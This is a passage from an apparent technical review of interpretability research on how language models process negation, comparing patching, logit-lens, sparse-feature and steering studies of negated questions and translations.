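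Yoon and colleagues took only the questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. The rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B-IT to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated their answers 40% and 52% of the time. When models did change their answer, 87–98% of the new answers were of the right type, such as a city for a question about a capital.

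These rates may overstate how often models mishandle negation in ordinary text. People rarely ask "What is never the capital of India?", and a model could reasonably treat the negation in such a question as a mistake. The judge checking the benchmark was instructed to accept unnatural questions as long as they were grammatical.

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also gave certain answers often to negated questions, and were especially likely to fail when one of these was the answer they had to avoid. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country would be wrong when asked about France. Models changed their answer less often in such cases in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare.

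### How "not" reaches the end of the prompt

The model has to combine "not" with the words it applies to and move the result to the final position, where it predicts the answer. Zhou and colleagues first trained simple classifiers on the vector at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian". By layer 4, these classifiers detected with almost perfect accuracy whether the prompt contained "not". The information is therefore decodable at that token, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it there, because they intervened only at the final position.

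Yoon and colleagues tested this part of the route with activation patching. They took the part of an attention layer's output that one group of words contributes to another, and replaced only that part with its value from the paired prompt. They measured the effect as recovery, the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes. To calculate it, they used the log-probability of the model's new answer minus that of its original answer, instead of a logit difference.

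In Gemma 3-12B-IT, patching what "not" contributes to phrases such as "the capital of" closed up to 15.1% of the gap, peaking in layers 8–11. Patching what those phrases contribute to the final position closed up to 21.9%, peaking in layers 22–25. The direct path from "not" to the final position accounted for only 1.3%. The model therefore seems to combine "not" with nearby words first and pass on the result later, although these separate patches do not prove that the two steps form a single chain. *How Language Models Compute Negation* similarly concludes that Gemma-3 and Qwen3 first add negation to the information about the relation, rather than applying it to the answer at a late stage.

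Zhou and colleagues used two interventions to study the final position in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the first, a version of path patching, they replaced the attention outputs of a few neighbouring layers in the negated run with those from the affirmative run. They then counted how often the preferred answer flipped to the affirmative one.

The second, attention sinking, uses the fact that heads tend to attend to the first token when they have no useful function to perform. Sinking a head restricts the current position to attending to itself and the first token, so the head cannot bring in information from the rest of the prompt. These two positions already receive 64–80% of the attention from the final position, so sinking is probably less disruptive than setting the outputs to zero. Sinking also adds nothing from an affirmative prompt, so if the answer flips, it must be because the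 model lost information it was using.

Both interventions sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers, so attention there is necessary for many of the correct answers. Neither intervention shows which earlier word the heads attended to, because sinking cuts off all earlier words. They also don't test whether the same attention outputs are sufficient to produce negation in an affirmative prompt.

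By this point, negation also changes the vector at the final position in a similar way across different questions. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, Yoon and colleagues averaged the difference between the vectors for negated and original prompts. At layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to this mean, where 1 means the same direction. They then subtracted the mean from negated prompts that the model had answered appropriately. The table shows how often the model then gave its answer to the original prompt.

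| Model | Layer | Original answer before | Original answer after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |

In Llama, the effect peaked at layer 13, so layer 24 was a poor choice. Another test used only factual questions and kept the intervention on while the model wrote its answer. In that test, subtracting the direction at layer 14 closed 21.0% of the gap. Layer 14 is close to where Zhou and colleagues found the important attention, though they used the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one. Qwen was still an exception, with only 5.0% of the gap closed at layer 16. A single direction therefore captures a substantial part of negation in three of the four models, but little of it in Qwen.

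### Reading the middle layers through the vocabulary

Sinking the attention near layer 14 shows that it matters, but not what it contributes. For this, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, the conversion of a vector into vocabulary scores, to a vector from an earlier layer:

logits = W_U · Norm(h)

Here h is the earlier vector, Norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns the result into one score per token. Researchers can apply the same calculation to the output of a single component to see which tokens' scores it raises or lowers.

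The logit lens, applied to the mid-layer attention outputs, gave "solid" among the top words for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues counted such cases by taking the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of layers 10 to 18 and using gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to check whether any expressed "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. It identified at least one in over 80% of the negated prompts. It also identified words related to Y among the lowest-scoring tokens in over 30%, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe. Both counts peaked at layer 14 in Llama. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both construction and suppression, and that construction is more important.

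The 80% figure is weaker evidence for construction than it looks. Each prompt supplies 9 × 10 = 90 tokens, and one match is enough for the prompt to count. The labelling instructions require clear evidence, but in their worked example, "commercial" and "Remaining" count as signs of "not biodegradable". Some matches may also have little to do with negation. "Solid" is closely associated with "gas", so it might rank highly after "indeed a gas" too. Running the same labelling on the affirmative prompts would show how many matches depend on "not".

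The logit lens also has more general limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that it is correlational, since projecting a vector onto the vocabulary does not test what the resulting words do in the model. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers can overwrite a high-ranking token, and that information the model relies on may not appear as a top token. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) finds that function vectors, directions that make a model carry out a task, can work even when the logit lens does not reveal the answer.

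The problem arises partly because middle layers may store information in a different format from the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) therefore uses a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer so that the lens's predictions resemble the model's final ones. Zhou and colleagues used the plain lens, without this correction. Their labels agree with their interventions at layer 14, so the words are unlikely to be just noise, but this agreement doesn't show that the words are why the attention matters.

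### What the sparse features add

To see how the model gets from these attention outputs to an answer, Zhou and colleagues looked for MLP layers that favour the negated answer. They measured each MLP's direct contribution to the logit difference:

c = output · (u_dog − u_frog)

Here u_dog and u_frog are the vectors that the model uses to score the two answers, and the output has already passed through the final normalisation. They subtracted the same contribution measured on the affirmative prompt. In a second comparison, they instead subtracted its value on the negated prompt with attention sunk. The MLPs that ranked in the top ten in both comparisons were mostly in layers 17–25.

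They then split those MLP outputs into features with the Llama Scope SAEs and ranked the features in the same way. They inspected 50 features for each of about 20 prompts by hand, about 1,000 in total, and found only 13 interpretable features that promoted a suitable answer. These covered 8 of the prompts. For the others, either they could not interpret the features or the entire effect was attributed to the reconstruction error.

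The successful features aren't negation features either. One in layer 22 promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic" after "not gases at room temperature". Another in layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. These features could be just as active in ordinary text about metals or Windows. They show which concepts the model has reached by those layers, but not how it combined "not" with the excluded concept. The evidence comes from attribution and the logit lens, so it doesn't establish that the features are necessary for the answers.

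The search found features for answers, perhaps because its ranking rewards a direct effect on the final scores, which favours late features close to a particular word. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues) instead reports a small set of features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Its task used invented words to keep out factual knowledge. A feature that represents negation itself may be easier to find at this early layer, before the model has computed an answer.

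### Three mechanisms in Gemma

Yoon and colleagues looked for components that change the answer after the negation signal has reached the final position. They ranked attention heads by how much negation changed their attention, and MLP neurons by an attribution-patching estimate of how much they favoured the new answer. From these components, they describe three mechanisms, with "Madrid" as the original answer and "Paris" as the new one:

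- Weaker retrieval: some heads attend less to "Spain", so they contribute less support for "Madrid".
- Category support: other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps cities in general likely.
- Candidate promotion: some neurons favour particular cities, such as "Paris".

The selected components were tested by restoring their values from the original prompt while the model processed the negated prompt. For Gemma 3-12B-IT, the table gives the changes in each answer's log-probability and the share of the gap closed.

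| Restored | Original answer | New answer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What head L31H13 reads from words like "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
| All outputs of five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| The five heads and 256 neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |

Random sets of the same size closed only 2.1% of the gap for heads and 0.1% for neurons, so the selected components clearly matter. The evidence that the three labels describe them accurately is weaker.

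There is good evidence overall for weaker retrieval, but L31H13 does not provide it, because its reading of "Spain" closes less than 1% of the gap. In the more convincing path experiment, patching everything that words like "Spain" contribute to the final position closed up to 15.6% of the gap, peaking in layers 28–31. Further tests showed that this effect came mainly from how much attention those words received, not from what their vectors contained. *How Language Models Compute Negation* also reports that reduced attention to the subject is a notable mechanism in late layers.

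The evidence for category support comes more from the logit lens, which shows, for example, that head L25H8 raises several answers of the right type both with and without negation. If L25H8 supports the whole category, removing it should make all those answers less likely, but removing it lowered the new answer by 0.49 and raised the original answer by 1.47. Both answers belong to the same category, so this result suggests that L25H8 at least partly suppresses the original one.

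The outputs of the candidate-promotion neurons often favoured the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was. However, doubling the changes that negation normally causes in these neurons lowered the original answer by 8.26 and the new answer by 1.06. The new answer became more likely relative to the original mostly because the original became less likely, so "promotion" at best partly describes what these neurons do.

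Yoon and colleagues also tested whether these components carry the effect of the negation signal. Subtracting the signal on 612 factual pairs brought back the original answer in 56.6% of cases. When they then set the selected heads and neurons to their usual values under negation, the rate fell to 17.4%. This is closer to a test of sufficiency, since the components restored most of the negated behaviour without the signal. However, the prompt still contained "not", so the test doesn't show that the components would produce negation in an affirmative question.

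### Separating the type of answer from the choice of answer

Yoon and colleagues looked for separate parts of the residual stream that control the type of answer (such as a city) and the choice within that type (such as "Paris" instead of "Madrid"). Neither part has to correspond to a single neuron or SAE feature, so they used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

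*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. Instead of replacing a whole activation, the researcher replaces only its part along a few learned directions:

h_new = h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

The vectors h and h′ come from two prompts. The columns of U are the learned directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose h = (3, 5), h′ = (7, 1) and U has the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Along that direction, h has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 and h′ has the value 5.0. Replacing 5.8 with 5.0 changes h to (2.52, 4.36) without changing its component at right angles to the direction. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts U by gradient descent until this replacement has the desired effect on the model's output.

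Yoon and colleagues trained two kinds of four-dimensional subspace on prompts without negation. The first is meant to capture the choice of answer. Replacing the part of the model's activations in that subspace for "What is the capital of Spain?" with the part for "What is the capital of France?" should make the model prefer "Paris". The second is meant to capture the type of answer. Swapping the part in that subspace between questions of different types should make answers of the other type more likely, but the training doesn't require any particular answer.

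On new prompts, the subspaces for choosing an answer closed 30–39% of the gap between the two answers in the Gemma models, 9–14% in Llama and 12–45% in Qwen, depending on the category. Random subspaces closed less than 1%. The subspaces for the type of answer also worked much better than random ones, and swapping these answer-type subspaces between two questions of the same type moved the choice of answer by only 1–5%. Information about the type of answer is therefore at least partly separable from information about which answer to choose.

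Negation mostly preserved the coordinates for the type of answer but shifted the coordinates for which answer of that type the model gives. Within a category, the shift tended to point in the same direction even when the original answers differed, and moving along that direction favoured the model's most common answer to negated questions. This supports the idea that the model has a default answer to negated questions in each category, and explains why it can fail when that default is the answer it should exclude.

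Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that similar coordinates don't prove that the category information has the same effect in negated prompts, since they tested the subspaces on prompts without negation. A subspace for choosing among cities could also be a collection of information about particular cities. The original DAS paper found a subspace that perfectly matched whether one word's meaning entails another's, but this turned out to consist of smaller representations of which words were present.

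### Why models still give the wrong answer

Language models often answer as if a negation weren't there, even though they detect it and have components that respond to it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to shortcut attention in later layers, which promotes answers associated with the negated phrase, such as "frog" for "amphibian". They tested this by sinking all attention at the final position in every layer from a chosen one to the last. The table gives the best result for each model on negated prompts, along with results for a cruder method that uses the logit lens to read the answer from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers after it.

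| Model | Sinking starts at | Normal accuracy | With sinking | With logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | layer 17 of 32 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | layer 23 of 28 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | layer 28 of 36 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2 | layer 27 of 42 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | layer 18 of 32 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| OLMo-2 | layer 21 of 32 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 61.6% |

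Sinking raised every model's accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed near its usual level, so sinking didn't simply make the models less certain of everything. It worked better than the logit lens, probably because the later MLP layers could still turn the constructed representation into an answer. About a third of the negated answers were still wrong, and the figures are somewhat optimistic because the best layer was chosen using the same prompts. In Llama, sinking only a few layers around layer 17 also improved accuracy, which puts the shortcut just after the useful attention near layer 14. Zhou and colleagues also found signs in OLMo 2 checkpoints that this bias forms early in training.

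Yoon and colleagues attribute failures to a correction that is too weak. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, negation reduced head L31H13's attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer. They then tried to strengthen the correction in 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer. Removing what five heads read from those words left 94.9% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the neurons' response to negation left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6%. Llama's results were similar, at 97.2%, 63.7% and 64.0%.

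So the neurons can overturn many wrong answers, but the retrieval heads contribute little. This is some evidence against the claim that failures come from too much retrieval of the original answer. If that claim were right, the heads should also support the original answer more strongly on questions the model later gets wrong. Yoon and colleagues did not find this in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3-4B-IT the support was weaker in failures. Confidence predicts repetition, but they have not shown that stronger retrieval through these heads causes it.

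The same failure can also be described as a shortcut that is too strong or a correction that is too weak. Suppose the shortcut adds 4 to the score for "frog", the correction adds 3 to the score for "dog", and nothing else affects either score. Removing the shortcut fixes the answer, and so does doubling the correction. We therefore can't tell from either result which of the two is abnormal. It would help to try attention sinking on Yoon and colleagues' repeated answers, since sinking removes far more late attention than their five-head intervention did.

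### Do the two accounts conflict?

The findings are mostly consistent about how negation affects the answer. "Not" changes the representation of nearby words, attention in the middle layers passes this change to the final position, and later MLP layers help choose the answer. The main disagreement is about suppression, which Zhou and colleagues find less often than construction but Yoon and colleagues treat as central.

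The findings differ partly because the two studies measured suppression differently. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of "Madrid" in the original question and 1 in the negated one. Yoon and colleagues would count this as suppression because the head's support has dropped by 3. Zhou and colleagues would not, because they looked only at which words had the lowest scores in the negated run, where the head still raises "Madrid". Their figure of just over 30% therefore leaves out weaker retrieval, the type of suppression that Yoon and colleagues emphasise.

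The restoration results give a rough comparison of the two effects on one scale. Restoring the 256 neurons raised the original answer by 4.05 and lowered the new one by 2.47, so about 62% of the change in the gap came from the original answer. For the five heads, it was about 60%. The split is approximate because probabilities add up to 1, so raising one answer tends to lower the others. Still, the split gives little support to the idea that construction dominates on these questions.

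The prompts probably matter as well. "Gas" has natural opposites in "solid" and "liquid", so a model can construct a useful concept for "not a gas". "Not the capital of Spain" covers every city except Madrid, and no single concept corresponds to it, so a model may have to make "Madrid" less likely and answer with a familiar city.

This also raises a doubt about the evidence for construction. "America" is a suitable answer to "not in Asia", but a model that promotes "America" by default might do so after "not in Africa" too. The labelling would count both cases as construction, even though the model did not use the excluded continent to choose the answer. Comparing the promoted words across several exclusions for the same subject would distinguish a constructed "not Y" from a default answer.

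Differences between the models are a less likely explanation for the conflict. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, and the neuron intervention overturned repeated answers in that model about as often as in Gemma. But Yoon and colleagues did their most detailed analysis on Gemma, and they used instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning could have changed the balance between the two mechanisms.

The table sorts the main claims by the evidence behind them.

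| Evidence | Prompts like "not an amphibian" | Questions like "not the capital of Spain" |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Mid-layer attention is necessary for many correct answers; late attention favours the wrong answer | "Not" acts mainly through other words; a shared direction carries part of the effect; selected heads and neurons shift the answer |
| Logit lens | Attention promotes "not Y" more often than it suppresses Y; some SAE features promote suitable answers | Some heads support a whole category; some neurons favour particular answers, with partial support from interventions |
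| Decoding or comparing activations | "Not" is decodable at the negated phrase by layer 4 | Negation mostly preserves the type of answer, within subspaces tested on affirmative prompts |

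## Can a single sparse feature add or remove negation?

The features that Zhou and colleagues found in negated prompts promoted particular answers, such as "metal". Nobody switched them on in an affirmative prompt to see whether the model would treat it as negated. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on translation. In each of three models, adding the decoder vector of a single feature usually adds negation to the translation of an affirmative sentence, and subtracting it usually removes negation from the translation of a negated one. This is strong evidence that the direction can control polarity, but it doesn't show that the model needs the feature.

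Translation is a convenient task for this because models rarely get the polarity wrong. In the six models Nguyen and colleagues tested, translations of natural sentences kept the polarity at least 97% of the time from English and at least 93% of the time into English. This gives researchers many correct outputs to try to change, unlike the negated questions in the previous section.

### Two sets of sentences

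The main dataset, Mini-minus-4, has 350 pairs of short sentences in each of four languages: English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote them. Nguyen and colleagues used 150 pairs per language to compute directions, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test, with no predicate in more than one group. The English sentences all contain a form of "be" or a modal verb, as in "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". Negating them doesn't require adding "did", so the two sentences in each pair differ by exactly one word.

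FLORES-minus-4 has 216 longer sentences from the FLORES-200 translation benchmark, each in all four languages. Language models reversed the polarity of each sentence's main clause and checked the results. Filters removed sentences with verbs such as "think" and "believe", and sentences where negation created a scope ambiguity. The remaining sentences are natural but easier to negate than most.

### Steering with the average difference

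Nguyen and colleagues began without sparse features. They took the residual-stream vector at the first token of the predicate, such as "finish", and averaged the difference over N = 150 pairs:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ(negated) − hᵢ(affirmative))

While the model translates a new sentence, they add a multiple of d at one layer, to the vector at every token t of the source sentence:

h′ₜ = hₜ + αd

A positive α should add negation and a negative α should remove it. Nguyen and colleagues tried strengths of 2, 4 and 6. They used contrastive activation addition, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise in the vector. That paper added the vector only after the prompt, whereas Nguyen and colleagues added it only to the source sentence. The vector can therefore affect the translation only through attention, and can't directly raise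 the score of "not" as the next word.

Take the French sentence "Mon père ne taille pas le rosier", which means "My father does not prune the rose bush". The model receives it with an instruction to translate it into English, and the researchers subtract the direction from each French token. "My father prunes the rose bush" would be a successful flip because it meets four conditions:

- Polarity: the translation is affirmative.
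- Language: it is in English, as requested.
- No breakdown: it has at least two words, and at least 30% of its tokens are different from one another.
- Content: it scores at least 30 out of 100 on chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, against the model's normal translation of "Mon père taille le rosier".

A sentence counts only if the model translated its polarity correctly without steering. The content condition is lenient enough that "My father waters the rose bush" would probably pass. However, when human annotators judged 800 outputs from Gemma-3-4B, they found only one false success. For FLORES-minus-4, another language model judged polarity and content, and the annotators rejected about one in fifteen of the flips it accepted.

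Steering with a direction from the same language added negation in 60–99% of cases and removed it in 74–100%, depending on the model and language. Random directions of the same length typically added no negation and removed it in at most 8% of cases. Directions also transferred between languages. The English direction added negation in 48–100% of cases across the four languages and removed it in 77–99%. The French direction in Llama transferred less well, removing negation from 43% of English sentences. Directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82, so they overlap substantially.

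### From the direction to one feature

To look for sparse features, Nguyen and colleagues used public SAEs and ranked features by the usual difference in average activation, here measured at the predicate. If δ_f is this difference for feature f and w_f is its decoder vector, the steering direction built from the top K features is

d_SAE = Σ δ_f w_f

This direction can be much shorter or longer than d, so they rescaled it to give a push of equal length:

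|α_SAE| = |α*| · ‖d‖ / ‖d_SAE‖

Here α* is the best strength for d in English at that layer, which was 4 in all three models. With a single feature, δ_f cancels out, and the intervention becomes

h′ₜ = hₜ ± 4‖d‖ · w_f / ‖w_f‖

So the push is four times as long as the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences, however active the feature normally is.

They first steered with the top ten features together at each layer in English and kept the layers where this worked: three in Gemma, five in Qwen and two in Llama. They then tried the top ten features in those layers one at a time, about 100 features, and chose the best one in each model. The table shows how often that feature added and removed negation in the test sentences. They did not use the last four languages to choose the features.

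| Source language | Gemma-3-4B, layer 4: added / removed | Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10: added / removed | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13: added / removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0% / 91.0% | 97.0% / 95.0% | 83.8% / 91.0% |
| Vietnamese | 91.0% / 95.9% | 93.0% / 93.9% | 72.0% / 57.1% |
| French | 97.0% / 95.0% | 99.0% / 97.0% | 87.0% / 92.0% |
| Chinese | 95.0% / 94.8% | 96.0% / 97.8% | 90.0% / 82.3% |
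| Russian | 96.0% / 99.0% | 96.0% / 95.0% | 91.5% / 94.9% |
| Hindi | 95.0% / 86.9% | 97.0% / 92.0% | 86.6% / 94.3% |
| Arabic | 97.0% / 95.0% | 99.0% / 96.0% | 92.8% / 92.2% |
| Indonesian | 92.9% / 97.0% | 93.0% / 99.0% | 77.2% / 91.9% |

On the FLORES sentences, the Gemma and Qwen features still added negation in over 90% of cases. Llama's did so in only 68% of French sentences and 63% of Chinese ones. Removal worked at least 91.6% of the time in every model and language, including Vietnamese in Llama, where it had worked on only 57.1% of the short sentences. The two sets had different judges as well as different sentences, so the reason their results differ is unclear.

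For the FLORES sentences, Nguyen and colleagues added the vector only to tokens in the main clause, which they had marked beforehand. The results therefore don't show that the feature helps the model identify which clause a negation applies to.

### What the three features respond to

The chosen features have similar effects but are active in different places. Nguyen and colleagues recorded where each one was active in the 150 negated and 150 affirmative sentences used to compute the directions:

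- Gemma's feature mostly marks the negation word. In the negated English sentences, it was active on "not" 132 times and on "cannot" 18 times.
- Llama's feature is mostly active in the negated context. In English, it was active on 83 full stops in negated sentences and on none in affirmative ones.
- Qwen's feature does both. It was active on "not" 132 times and on the full stop 107 times, and on neither in affirmative sentences.

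Gemma's feature also has some false positives. It was active 41 times on the Chinese word 很 ("very") in affirmative sentences, where 很 often appears in the position the negation word 不 would take. It was active on the Vietnamese word "tôi" ("I") equally often in negated and affirmative sentences.

The features in Qwen and Llama carry information past the negation word, as a representation of a negated clause would have to. But the sentences have only one clause, so a feature that stays on after any negative word would give the same result.

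A feature that detects negation words is enough to explain Gemma's results. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track tokens in the input, from output features, which promote particular next tokens. In the Gemma 2 models they studied, features in the first half of the layers were mostly input features with almost no direct effect on the output. Gemma's negation feature, at layer 4, looks like an input feature. It can still control whether a translation is negated, because a translation reproduces the meaning of the source sentence. If the model processes a French sentence as if it contained "ne … pas", it will write "not" wherever English grammar puts it.

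Nguyen and colleagues found that steering also works when the translation has no separate negation word. In 44 cases, the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling" or "rarely". Subtracting the average-difference direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them (68%). For example, "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion" became "We want to participate in the discussion". But the Chinese sentences all contain 不, so the intervention may have just cancelled that word. They report this result only for the average-difference direction, not for the single features.

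### Subtracting a direction is not switching a feature off

The removal results don't show that the features are necessary, because Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount at every source token, including those where the feature was already off. Suppose a feature has activation 10 at "not" in "He is not happy" and 0 at the other words, its decoder vector has length 1, and the push has length 12. The two interventions leave these amounts of the feature's direction:

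| | He | is | not | happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Feature set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push subtracted | −12 | −12 | −2 | −12 |

An SAE of this type never gives a feature a negative activation, so subtraction can produce a state that the feature cannot ordinarily represent. That state may act as a signal that the sentence is emphatically affirmative, which could override negation information stored elsewhere.

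The Vietnamese result in Llama suggests that subtracting the feature's direction does more than cancel the feature's own activity. The frequently activating tokens that the paper lists for this feature account for only five activations across the 150 negated Vietnamese sentences. If the feature is off in most of them, setting it to zero would change nothing in those sentences. Yet subtracting its direction removed the negation from 57.1% of the Vietnamese test sentences.

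*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that setting features to zero was ineffective for removing knowledge, while scaling their activations to negative values worked.

The missing test is to subtract only what the feature contributes at each source token. The feature is necessary if translations of negated sentences then become affirmative far more often than they do after removing random features that are active about as often and as strongly. Translations of affirmative sentences should stay the same, which would rule out general damage.

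*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) is a good model for this test. It examines features for learning a task from examples in the prompt. Setting nine of these features to zero, while keeping the reconstruction error, reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing matched random sets of features left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

If removing one negation feature has little effect, the next step would be to remove the top features together. Information about the word "not" is probably spread across many features and the reconstruction error of the original vector at that word, so a single feature could be effective for controlling negation without being necessary for it.

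### Strength and selection

The steering results show that adding the direction is sufficient to produce negation, but only at the strength used. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in English, adding the average-difference direction at Gemma's layer 4 produced negation in 9.2% of cases at twice the direction's natural length, 96.9% at four times and 67.3% at six times. They did not test its natural length. At Qwen's layer 10, twice the natural length was already enough to add negation in 95% of cases.

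Matching the lengths may make the push from Gemma's feature even stronger. At layer 10, a massive activation in one dimension accounts for 86–93% of the direction's squared length but has no effect on polarity. If layer 4 is similar and the feature's decoder vector mostly avoids that dimension, a push of equal length from the feature would be about 2.6 to 3.7 times as strong as the direction's in the other dimensions.

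A better test of sufficiency would set the feature to the value it has in the matching negated sentence. This is straightforward for the Qwen and Llama features, because the affirmative and negated sentences both have a predicate and a full stop. Gemma's feature is mostly active at "not", which the affirmative sentence lacks, so that sentence would need a filler word such as "now" in the same position.

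Choosing features by how well they steer favours directions that can change the output, whether or not the model normally uses them to do so, as with the number feature 4:mlp:961 in Pythia. The negation features are more convincing because, apart from Llama's in Vietnamese, they usually separate negated from affirmative sentences without any intervention. Choosing features this way shouldn't have inflated the success rates much, because the test sentences have new predicates and most are in other languages.

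Most of the other features that Nguyen and colleagues tried gave little control over polarity, even though they were among the ten most active on negated sentences in their layer. Strong steering therefore doesn't work with every negation-related feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are often not the best for steering, so there may be better negation features outside the top ten.

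The search also found suitable features in only a few layers, while the average difference worked across most early and middle layers. In Gemma, using the top ten features together worked at layers 4, 7 and 14. The residual stream at layer 5 presumably retains most of what was in it at layer 4, so the gaps probably reflect which features each SAE happened to learn more than where the model represents negation.

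### Are the features shared across languages?

A feature chosen in English that controls negation in seven other languages is good evidence of a shared representation. This seems to conflict with a result in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025). Brinkmann and colleagues found many shared features for concepts such as number, gender and tense, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the paper's result for negative polarity as weak sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves mention negative polarity only as an exception to the general agreement between their two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B.

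The two studies measured sharing differently. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe for each concept in each language, then used attribution patching to find the 32 features that most affected each probe. They measured sharing as the number of features common to the languages divided by the number of distinct features across their sets. This overlap reached 50% for some concepts. But if two languages share one negation feature and each has 31 others of its own, the overlap is only 1/63, or 1.6%, even if the shared feature is the one that controls translation. Low overlap is therefore compatible with the results of Nguyen and colleagues.

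Brinkmann and colleagues also ran causal tests, mostly on the probes. Removing all features shared by at least two languages cut the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, while removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%. This shows that the probes rely on shared features, but not that the model does. They also steered translations with single features for number, gender and tense, often successfully, but did not try polarity.

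A feature that is active in several languages may still have no useful effect in any of them. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, which has the same lead author as the negation study, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model start translating. In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B, 22 features were consistently active across four combinations of source, target and instruction language. They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt. In each model, only one feature clearly improved translations when doubled and harmed them when set to zero, and it did so in most of the 23 language settings tested.

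A test that only set features to zero would have made another Gemma 3 feature look like the best candidate. Setting that feature to zero lowered COMET, a 100-point score for translation quality, by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered the score, by 1 to 6 points. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* did not test features in combination, so the other 21 features in each model could still matter as a group.

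These results make it more impressive that the negation features transferred, because even a feature that is active in every language may well not transfer. But Nguyen and colleagues tested only one negation feature per model outside English. Testing all the features that worked in English would show whether transfer is typical of negation features or particular to these three.

### Other negations and other tasks

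The evidence covers only the main negation word of each language. Nguyen and colleagues leave prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "fail" and "lack" for future work. Their datasets also exclude sentences negated by words such as "never" and "nobody". "Nobody saved the author" would be a useful test, because the negation is in the subject and there is no "not" to cancel.

Testing sentences with double negation would help show what the features represent. Reversing the polarity of "He did not fail to pay" gives "He failed to pay". An intervention that removed every sign of negation might instead give "He paid", which means roughly the same as the original. Nguyen and colleagues also do not report adding the vector to a sentence that is already negated. In their experiments, the researcher decides whether to add or subtract the vector, so it sets the polarity to a chosen value, whereas a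 negation operation would reverse whatever polarity the sentence already had.

The features have also been tested only in translation, where a model can succeed by carrying "not" over into another language. Answering "What is not the capital of Spain?" also requires it to name a different city. Models often answer "Madrid" even when the question contains "not", so adding a negation feature to "What is the capital of Spain?" might not change the answer. A more informative experiment would strengthen the feature in negated questions that a model gets wrong. If the answers improved, a weak negation signal would be part of the problem. If they didn't, but the same intervention still controlled negation in translations of those questions, the problem would more likely be how the model uses the signal to choose an answer.

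## Do models represent the passive itself, or only its words?

A "passive feature" that is active on "The author was saved by the lawyer" could be tracking any of three things:

- The form: the sentence contains "was" and "by".
- The voice: the sentence contains a passive clause, whichever words mark it.
- The roles: the lawyer did the saving and the author needed it. The model has to work this out from the voice and the order of the nouns.

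Comparing this sentence with "The lawyer saved the author" can reveal features for the form or the voice, but not for the roles, because the roles are the same in both. Other sentences can distinguish features for form, voice and roles. The table shows whether an idealised feature of each type would be active at the full stop.

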